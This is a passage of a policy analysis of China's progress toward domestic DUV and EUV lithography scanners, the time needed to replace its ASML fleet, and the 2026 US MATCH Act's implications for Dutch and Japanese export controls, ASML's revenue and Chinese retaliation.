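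The AI Futures Project derives its dates from ASML's history in two ways. The first uses the 30 years the whole industry took to get from the first DUV scanner in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Starting instead from ASML's first KrF scanner in 1991 shortens the gap to 27 years, and adding that to the date of SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011, gives 2038.

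The second method compares individual machines. The AI Futures Project judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML produced the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, eight years after 2007, and TSMC began making such chips commercially three years later. If China takes as long, it will have a comparable scanner in 2033 and use its own scanners to make 7 nm chips commercially in 2036.

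These are starting points for a forecast, and the AI Futures Project lists reasons to adjust them in both directions. China could move faster because its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, can take its machines apart and have recruited some of its former staff. Increasingly capable AI could also speed up software and simulation, though the forecasters are very uncertain by how much. But China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's partners had, which could slow progress.

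The method's weakness is that it depends on a single company. It also assumes that SMEE's slow first 20 years are relevant to Yuliangsheng, which was founded in 2022 and has different backers. The method of matching machines is therefore more persuasive, though it relies on a guess about a prototype that no outsider has measured.

The July reports are compatible with the June forecast, although ChinaTechNews presented them as an embarrassment for it. The forecasters already knew about the SMIC trial and Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027, and they expected the 2027 machine to resemble the NXT:1950i. By the AI Futures Project's dates, ASML took six years to get from the NXT:1950i to the NXT:1980Di, and nine to get to TSMC's 7 nm production. If Aishengna matched the NXT:1950i in 2026, a year early, the same pace would lead to equivalent milestones in 2032 and 2035, so the July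 news would bring the forecast forward by about one year.

UBS published its forecast after the July reports. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* explains that the bank's analysts studied patents on light sources and lasers and judged China to be where ASML was in 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion scanner. At ASML's pace, China would have an equivalent of the NXT:1950i in about 2031, which agrees with the later end of UBS's range, but would not make 7 nm chips commercially on its own machines until about 2040. Patents are a rough measure because they describe inventions, not how reliably a machine runs.

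The Dutch licence requirement applies only to scanners with good overlay, and many mediocre Chinese machines would not replace those. TNW therefore goes too far in inferring that Europe's strongest lever over Chinese chipmaking will probably expire within five years.

China's chip industry is more ambitious. In March 2026, a group that included the heads of the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". The group suggested aiming for stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line, both using only Chinese equipment, apparently by 2030. Even if China met that goal, large-scale 7 nm production would come a few years later, close to the AI Futures Project's earliest date.

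### Domestic EUV machines

Chinese EUV scanners are further away. A government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 that produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the project told Reuters 2030 was more realistic. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines.

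In July 2024, Fouquet expected China to struggle to recreate EUV, according to Fortune (2024). In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within a decade. UBS agrees, and the AI Futures Project's dates run from 2037 to 2044. So immersion scanners will remain the most advanced machines China can use in volume for the next several years.

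### How long replacing ASML's fleet would take

China has about 350 immersion scanners, nearly all of them from ASML. Aishengna's plans allow a simple calculation of when it could have built as many. In both cases below, production starts with five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027:

- If output then doubles every year, Aishengna builds 40, 80, 160 and 320 machines in the next four years. The running total is 305 at the end of 2030 and 625 at the end of 2031, so it passes 350 in 2031.
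- If output instead grows by 20 machines a year, the total is 305 at the end of 2031 and 425 at the end of 2032, so it passes 350 in 2032.

The two paths give almost the same date because they differ little until 2029. Both assume that a Chinese scanner does as much work as one of ASML's. A machine that exposes 30 percent fewer wafers an hour and runs 30 percent less of the time does about half as much work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so China would need about 700 of them.

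| Work done by a Chinese scanner, compared with ASML's | Machines needed | Year reached if output doubles | Year reached if output grows by 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 350 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 70% | 500 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 50% | 700 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 33% | 1,050 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 25% | 1,400 | 2033 | 2038 |

Slower machines would hardly matter if output kept doubling, because each year's production would exceed that of all previous years combined. But doubling for so long is implausible, since Aishengna would have to build 160 scanners in 2030 and 320 in 2031. ASML has made immersion scanners for two decades and expects to ship about 130 in 2026. Increasing output by 20 scanners each year is more plausible but still ambitious, since Aishengna would pass ASML's 2026 output in 2033. If it stayed at 20 a year, it would not reach 350 until 2044.

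China would also need far fewer scanners to make its AI chips than to match the whole fleet. Under the assumptions used earlier, a Chinese scanner doing half the work of an ASML machine could support about 1,825 wafers a month at 7 nm. Five of them could expose the roughly 8,300 wafers a month that Huawei's 2026 plan required at a 20 percent yield. If their weaker overlay cut the yield to 5 percent, producing the same number of working dies would take 19 scanners, about as many as Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

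A Chinese scanner comparable to ASML's NXT:1950i might not align 7 nm layers well enough to produce a useful yield. Chinese scanners could help sooner by taking over 28 nm production, which would free ASML machines for advanced chips. This could start to weaken the allied controls around 2028, several years before China can make 7 nm chips on its own scanners.

### Whether the controls speed up replacement

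ASML argues that restrictions will lead China to build its own scanners sooner. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the pending American bill to tighten them would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang. Fouquet compared China to someone stranded in a desert without food and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the remark approvingly. Both ASML and the Chinese government want the sales to continue, so their agreement is weak evidence for the argument.

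Nikkei Asia found that the combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers had grown by 473 percent since 2019, and that SMIC and CXMT had accepted significant yield losses to use domestic machines. One Chinese equipment executive said chipmakers had no choice but to keep giving local suppliers a chance. American firms supplied about half of YMTC's equipment before the United States restricted the company in 2022. TrendForce reports that YMTC is now moving towards factories equipped mostly with Chinese machines.

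CSIS replies that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chips, and the 2015 roadmap came three years before the first major American restrictions. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the restrictions, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China's greatest successes came in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls and American companies such as Tesla trained Chinese suppliers.

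The comparison with solar cells and cars shows that China can catch up without the push of export controls. It does not show that controls have no effect, because scanners are much harder to build, as CSIS points out. CSIS also concedes that the restrictions strengthened China's desire for its own equipment. Fear of future restrictions was enough for YMTC to put more than 800 people, some from its suppliers, to work on removing American technology in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it.

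Figures published since the CSIS paper somewhat support ASML's side. Chinese suppliers' share of equipment purchases by China's chip factories rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025, roughly the period since the American rules of October 2022. Their share of lithography purchases was only 18 percent, mostly machines for packaging and older chips. The controls seem to have helped Chinese firms most where they already had working products.

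The dates in lithography also fit the idea that restrictions sped up China's scanner development. SMEE spent 20 years in an open market without selling a competitive scanner. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020, and SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng were founded in 2021 and 2022. Aishengna was set up five months after the Dutch government announced its controls. But the American measures against Huawei came first and probably supplied most of the motivation. The Dutch and Japanese rules added to it when China was already building a competitor.

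Chinese toolmakers also need parts and expert advice, not just motivation. Before October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell them both, and the controls made both harder to get. CSIS suggests that this loss of help may explain the slower growth in research spending, but it cannot rule out that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign machines and had less need of local ones. The controls have probably made China try harder while making each step more difficult, and the sales figures do not show the two effects separately.

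@lithos_graphein argues that continued ASML sales keep Chinese toolmakers out of the market, and this view has some support. The AI Futures Project points out that a factory that can get an ASML scanner earns more by using it. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory.

Aishengna's orders weaken this argument. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT agreed to take its first machines in a year when China was still buying billions of euros' worth of equipment from ASML. The government can tell factories to test domestic scanners whatever the cost, and ASML's presence can even help Chinese toolmakers. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share data and settings from their foreign machines so that local suppliers can fine-tune their own.

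Aishengna is currently short of parts rather than customers, so a complete ban on ASML's sales would not help it build many more than five scanners in 2026 or 20 in 2027. China bought at least 70 immersion scanners from ASML in 2025. Once Aishengna can produce that many a year, a ban would leave it with nearly the whole Chinese market and data from every factory on how its machines perform. The longer the Dutch keep licensing scanners for older chips, the more of those factories will have an alternative to Aishengna's.

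## The MATCH Act and the dispute over compelling allies

Dutch officials still license immersion scanners for Chinese factories that make older chips. The MATCH Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan about five months to end such sales. If they refused, the United States would extend its own controls to the machines.

### What the House bill requires

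Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill makes the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security and the secretary of state responsible for carrying it out. The table shows when its deadlines would fall if the bill were signed on 20 December 2026.

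| Time after signing | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 December 2026 | Officials open talks with every friendly country that makes covered equipment |
| 60 days | 18 February 2027 | They send Congress a list of covered equipment and covered factories |
| 90 days | 20 March 2027 | They brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives and the countries that have not yet acted |
| 150 days | 19 May 2027 | They tighten the American rules, and either certify that all supplier countries have matched them or list those that have not |
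| 240 days | 17 August 2027 | Latest date for the certification, if officials use the one extension |
| 5 years | 20 December 2031 | The Act expires |

Officials would ask the allies for two kinds of control. The first would require a licence, with a policy of refusal, to send covered equipment anywhere in China except to foreign-owned factories already operating there. The second would require a similar licence to send almost any item to a covered factory or to provide servicing there. An ally could also satisfy the bill with rules that have the same practical effect.

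The extension would last up to 90 days and need the agreement of the secretaries of defence and energy. Officials would have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and report what they had done to prevent stockpiling. The risk of stockpiling is substantial, because at the 2025 rate of roughly 70 to 86 machines a year, ASML would deliver 29 to 35 immersion scanners to China in 150 days and 46 to 57 in 240 days, even if Chinese buyers did not speed up their orders.

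If officials could not certify that every ally had matched the controls, they would have to claim American jurisdiction over covered machines from the countries on their list, restrict the use of essential components already under American control, or do both. They would also have to refuse licences for servicing at covered factories. They could lift these controls once an ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

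The definition of covered equipment includes all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the exemption for ASML's NXT:1965i. It also covers any machine that China and the other countries of concern do not make in high volume to the market leader's standard. Dry ArF scanners seem to meet that test, since Chinese makers have sold almost none. If so, the bill could also close the gap that SemiAnalysis identified in 2023. Canon, which makes only dry scanners, would then have as much reason to worry as Nikon.

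The equally broad definition of covered factories includes Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and any plant that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong owns or has ever owned. Officials would no longer have to determine whether an SMIC plant was making 28 nm or 7 nm chips. This would remove the main opportunity for diversion, but it would also end sales to these companies' plants that make only older chips.

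The Act's five-year expiry fits the technical forecasts badly. A law signed in December 2026 would lapse in December 2031, just before the AI Futures Project's earliest forecast date for large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese scanners. Regulations issued under the Act might outlast it, because the Commerce Department has its own authority over exports, but a president could then relax them without congressional approval.

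### The Senate version and the House amendments

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April with Republican James Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. It has the same deadlines of 60, 90 and 150 days and the same extension. The two versions differ on several points that affect how the law would work, although ChinaTalk considers them identical in substance and different mainly in tone.

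| | House, as introduced | Senate, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers U.S. controls on an ally | Officials do not certify that all supplier countries have matched | Officials certify that diplomacy with that country has failed and that delay would harm U.S. security |
| When China makes enough of a machine to exempt it | "High volume", undefined | 75 percent of demand from countries of concern |
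| Servicing controls | Any covered item at a covered factory | Items that are also under the jurisdiction of an ally that has not matched |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The most important difference between the House and Senate texts is what triggers the controls. Under the House text, officials must impose them even if they have taken no other action, while under the Senate text the controls follow only after officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy. An administration that did not want a dispute with The Hague could keep negotiating and withhold the certification. That would violate the deadline, but ASML's sales would continue in the meantime.

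The Senate text also defines a comparable Chinese machine as one that chipmakers based outside the countries of concern would consider at least as good as the market leader's, taking account of cost, speed, reliability and precision. If the countries of concern wanted 100 machines of some type a year, Chinese firms would have to make 75 of them to that standard. This test sensibly ties controls to whether China could replace the imports, but it would not exempt immersion scanners, because both bills list them by name.

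Industry objected to the first House version, and Baumgartner soon drafted a narrower substitute, which Reuters describes in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). The substitute kept the country-wide restriction on immersion scanners and the ban on sales to the SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities that may not receive American tools. It dropped the country-wide restriction on cryogenic etching machines, which Lam Research makes in California and Tokyo Electron makes in Japan. It still required licences for servicing but no longer directed officials to refuse them.

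On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended substitute by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If the servicing clause stayed as Reuters described it, an administration could approve all of ASML's maintenance work and still comply with that part of the law. Allowing this was a larger concession than the loss of the etching machines, because the servicing ban is the part that could reduce the capacity China already has.

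### From a separate bill to the defence bill

By late November, supporters planned to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to 王. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so it can carry measures that might not get a vote alone. On 5 December, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress hoped to finish before its holiday recess.

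Senators gave different impressions of the MATCH Act's chances. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that export-control legislation from Ricketts and two other senators was "baked into" the Senate's defence bill, though he did not mention the MATCH Act by name, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had said the act might not make it into the defence bill because it was too broad and needed changes first. Both senators could be right, since negotiators often remove measures from one chamber's version before the final vote.

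The MATCH Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee, though Gallego expected enough political support for further restrictions on chip technology.

### The case for compelling allies

Supporters argue that American toolmakers face restrictions their foreign competitors avoid. John Moolenaar, who co-sponsored the House bill, said it would "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to MeriTalk. The complaint is fair for servicing, because American companies are no longer allowed to service tools in advanced Chinese factories.

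It is much weaker for scanners. No American company makes them, so a country-wide ban on immersion scanners would take sales from ASML and, to a small extent, Nikon. The April amendments made the burden more uneven by removing a restriction that would have affected an American company and keeping the one that falls on a Dutch company. Khan warned in 2021 that controlling lithography alone would put the cost on the allies. He nevertheless supports the bill. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Khan, by then a former White House official, argues that it would "decisively close gaps" that could undermine the controls in the long term.

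The second argument is that diplomacy has taken too long. ChinaTalk describes years of cooperative negotiation "to little avail" and presents the deadline as the end of a grace period. Negotiation has achieved more than that suggests. The allies' equipment lists now nearly match the American one, although the allies have not adopted a policy of refusing licenses or ended servicing. But reaching that point took almost two years, and China received at least 80 immersion scanners in the meantime, so supporters have good reason to want a deadline.

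They also want the rules set by statute, so that a president could not offer China scanners in exchange for concessions on something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and the Trump administration has considered relaxing them. The administration has also clashed with Congress over sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 AI chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* adds that a subsidiary SMIC created next year would come under the controls automatically, whereas officials now have to assess each subsidiary separately.

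ChinaTalk compares the bill to two earlier laws. In 1974, the Jackson-Vanik amendment denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union while the White House was seeking better relations. In 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act guaranteed arms sales to Taiwan after President Carter withdrew diplomatic recognition. In both cases, Congress set a limit that presidents could not bargain away, and the other government had less reason to blame the president for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed that effect when discussing a different bill, telling Congress it was useful to be able to "refer things to the Hill" when negotiating with China.

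The MATCH Act would bind the executive branch less than supporters suggest. Officials would decide which factories count as advanced, whether an ally's policy has the same practical effect as a ban, and, under the House substitute, whether to license servicing. The original House text applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that largely exempts such decisions from court review, which would make it hard for companies to challenge a harsh decision or for the bill's supporters to challenge a generous certificate. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce only the minimum.

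Chinese factories already have about 350 immersion scanners and could keep many of them running for years. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, therefore overstated the bill's effect when he said that without the machines and parts it restricts, "China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

### Dutch and European objections, and Japan's exposure

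The Dutch government set out its position in two sets of answers to parliament. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma gave the first in May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, the official record of parliamentary questions). He shared the general concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but objected mainly that each country is responsible for its own export control law, so Washington should not legislate for Dutch exports. He also warned that such broad measures could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable.

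Sjoerdsma described Dutch policy as "surgical" and defended its country-neutral, case-by-case licensing. The MATCH Act calls for nearly the opposite approach, in which rules target named countries and licenses are denied by default.

The bill allows rules with "the same practical effect," which leaves some room for compromise. The Netherlands could keep a country-neutral list, add the NXT:1965i within days and quietly refuse most Chinese applications. But national controls must be justified on public security or human rights grounds, and it would be hard to refuse every plant that makes chips for washing machines on those grounds. The government would probably have to interpret public security more broadly.

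Servicing is a harder legal problem for both allies. Because their export rules do not apply abroad, neither government has clear power to stop a Chinese engineer in Shanghai from repairing a scanner with parts from a local warehouse. They could restrict further deliveries of controlled parts, but a general ban on servicing might require new legislation. The 150-day deadline leaves a parliament very little time to pass it, and the extension to 240 days helps only if an ally has already begun.

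Members of the Dutch parliament also asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma did not directly answer in May, or in June when asked about the risk of legal claims (Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). He said the impact would depend on the detailed regulations and any exceptions.

Opposition in the Netherlands has grown since then. In June, Sjoerdsma raised the bill with U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November, Dutch members of parliament urged the government to resist, and some called for protective measures at the European level, 王 reports. Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Rob Jetten promised to do "everything in their power" to get the proposal scrapped, and Sjoerdsma arranged further talks in Washington for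 9 and 10 December.

The European Commission supports the Dutch position. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in early December that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have one side impose them. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had responded to the EU's questions by calling the bill an initiative of Congress. The bill did originate in Congress, so a promise from the administration would not settle the matter for the Europeans.

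Japan's interests only partly overlap with those of the Netherlands. Nikon sells so few immersion scanners that a ban would mainly deprive it of customers it hoped to win. Tokyo Electron has more to lose, because it services etching and deposition machines in Chinese factories. The House substitute removed one of the company's objections by dropping cryogenic etching, but kept the restrictions on sales to barred SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities.

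### How much revenue is at risk

China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected sales in 2026, or roughly €8.9 billion. ASML could lose at most that much in a year, unless Chinese demand rises. 葉 reports that JPMorgan estimated the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk.

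The two estimates differ mainly in what they count as lost. The $9 billion estimate is €7.7 billion at the exchange rate implied by Manufacturing Dive's figures for ASML's 2025 results (€32.7 billion, or about $38.2 billion), which is nearly all of ASML's Chinese business, including dry scanners and servicing. JPMorgan's figure is half of China's current share, so the bank presumably expects ASML to keep some Chinese sales, replace some elsewhere, or both.

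Multiplying the earlier estimates of 70 to 86 immersion scanners sold to China in 2025 by that year's average price of $82.5 million (about €71 million) gives a result between the two.

| What ASML loses | Annual sales lost | Share of expected 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 70 immersion scanners | €4.9 billion | 11% |
| 86 immersion scanners | €6.1 billion | 14% |
| IO+'s upper estimate | €7.7 billion | 17% |
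| All sales and servicing in China | €8.9 billion | 20% |

The first two rows leave out servicing and overstate the loss slightly, since foreign-owned factories in China could still buy machines. They also include many scanners that ASML could probably sell to other customers, because it expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. The loss would become more serious when the shortage ends, because ASML would have fewer customers in a downturn and China would have its own supplier.

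### Whether Washington could enforce the threat

According to ChinaTalk, a company that kept servicing covered factories in defiance of the American rules could in theory face fines, seizure of its assets or the loss of American technology. Cutting ASML off completely would be self-defeating, because it is the only maker of EUV scanners and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on it. Without American parts, ASML could not finish machines for American chip plants either, and the companies that design AI chips in the United States would soon have trouble getting them made.

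A narrower penalty is much more credible. The bill lets officials restrict the use of essential components, so they could allow Cymer to supply lasers for scanners going to Taiwan or Arizona but not Shanghai. ASML could fit the Chinese machines with Japanese lasers from Gigaphoton instead. But the United States could still claim jurisdiction over those machines through any chip in them made with American technology, and could fine ASML's American subsidiary. These measures would not interrupt deliveries to other customers and might even speed them up, since China took more than half of ASML's immersion scanners in 2025.

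Washington might never have to punish ASML, because the company has obeyed such rules before, including when the United States claimed jurisdiction over its NXT:1970i and 1980i machines. Manufacturing Dive reported that ASML's shares fell when Congress introduced the MATCH Act, and the drop suggests that investors also expected the company to comply. Servicing would be harder to police, since local engineers do most of it and much of the work leaves no customs record.

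A serious conflict would arise only if the Dutch government or the EU forbade ASML to comply with the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but declined to speculate about using them. The best known is a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, including some on Cuba and Iran. If the EU extended it to the act, ASML would have to break either European or American law.

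European governments have won a dispute like this before. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. With little consultation, it ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work. European governments shared American concerns about the crisis in Poland, which had prompted the order, but they were outraged that Washington claimed authority over companies on their territory. They told the companies to resume work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

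ChinaTalk gives three reasons why the MATCH Act might turn out differently:

- The United States has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and the bill gives them months more.
- The two governments have already accepted some American extraterritorial authority over chip equipment.
- Western Europe wanted the pipeline for its energy security, whereas scanner sales to China mainly benefit particular companies.

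The last argument is the most persuasive. In 1982, European governments told companies to finish a project that would heat European homes. A Dutch government would now have to tell ASML to equip SMIC, even though it agrees that some of those sales are dangerous. The argument about prior acceptance is weaker. When the United States claimed jurisdiction over the 1970i and 1980i, the Dutch government took back the licensing decisions. The MATCH Act would also let it handle licensing, but only if it refused nearly every application, which would leave it little discretion.

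The new dispute is also more dangerous than the pipeline dispute, which Reagan ended by withdrawing his own order. A president could not withdraw a statute, so if European governments held firm, the conflict could last until Congress changed the law or the House version expired.

Enforcement could also lead allies to cooperate less with the United States. Dutch officials learn from ASML's licence applications who will use each machine, and American officials need such information to spot diversion. ChinaTalk argues that the relationship would survive, noting that allies have put up with American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. But those threats may have made European governments less willing to make another concession.

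### Chinese retaliation and the allies' choices

China has answered earlier controls with limits on mineral exports. On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its scanner order, Beijing announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. In December 2024, it banned exports of both to the United States one day after Washington announced its wider equipment rule. In October 2025, it announced rare-earth controls that would apply even to some foreign-made goods containing 0.1 percent Chinese material by value, imitating the American de minimis rule. It suspended these controls a month later during a truce with Washington.

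Beijing justified these measures on security grounds, but their timing strongly suggested retaliation. The 2023 licence requirement applied to all countries, while the 2024 ban applied only to the United States, which had exempted the Netherlands and Japan from much of its own new rule. An ally that let Washington take the lead could therefore hope to avoid the worst of the retaliation.

Complying with American restrictions has become riskier for ASML. In his June answers, Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree against what Beijing considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. The decree allows countermeasures that can also apply outside China, and Beijing has announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out foreign rules of this kind. If ASML stopped servicing Chinese scanners because an American law required it, the company could be put on that list, and its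 employees in China would also be at risk.

Beijing has so far responded to the bill with criticism. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of using pretexts "to coerce other countries into joining its technological blockade against China", according to Reuters. ChinaTalk wrote that China might retaliate less if Congress forced the decision on an unwilling president, but that it might restrict rare earths regardless of who was responsible. Sjoerdsma refused to guess but noted that the chip industry's supply chains are easily disrupted.

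The decree gives an ally a reason to pass its own law. If the Netherlands adopted its own ban, ASML would be obeying Dutch law and could better defend itself against the charge of enforcing an American ban. But Beijing could then hold the Dutch government responsible and restrict mineral exports to the whole country, or to the EU. If the Dutch waited for the United States to impose the controls, they could blame Congress, but ASML would bear the risk of Chinese penalties. Case-by-case licensing lets the Dutch avoid that choice, since they can refuse a dangerous sale without announcing a policy against China. They therefore have a reason to try to stop the bill rather than bargain over its terms.
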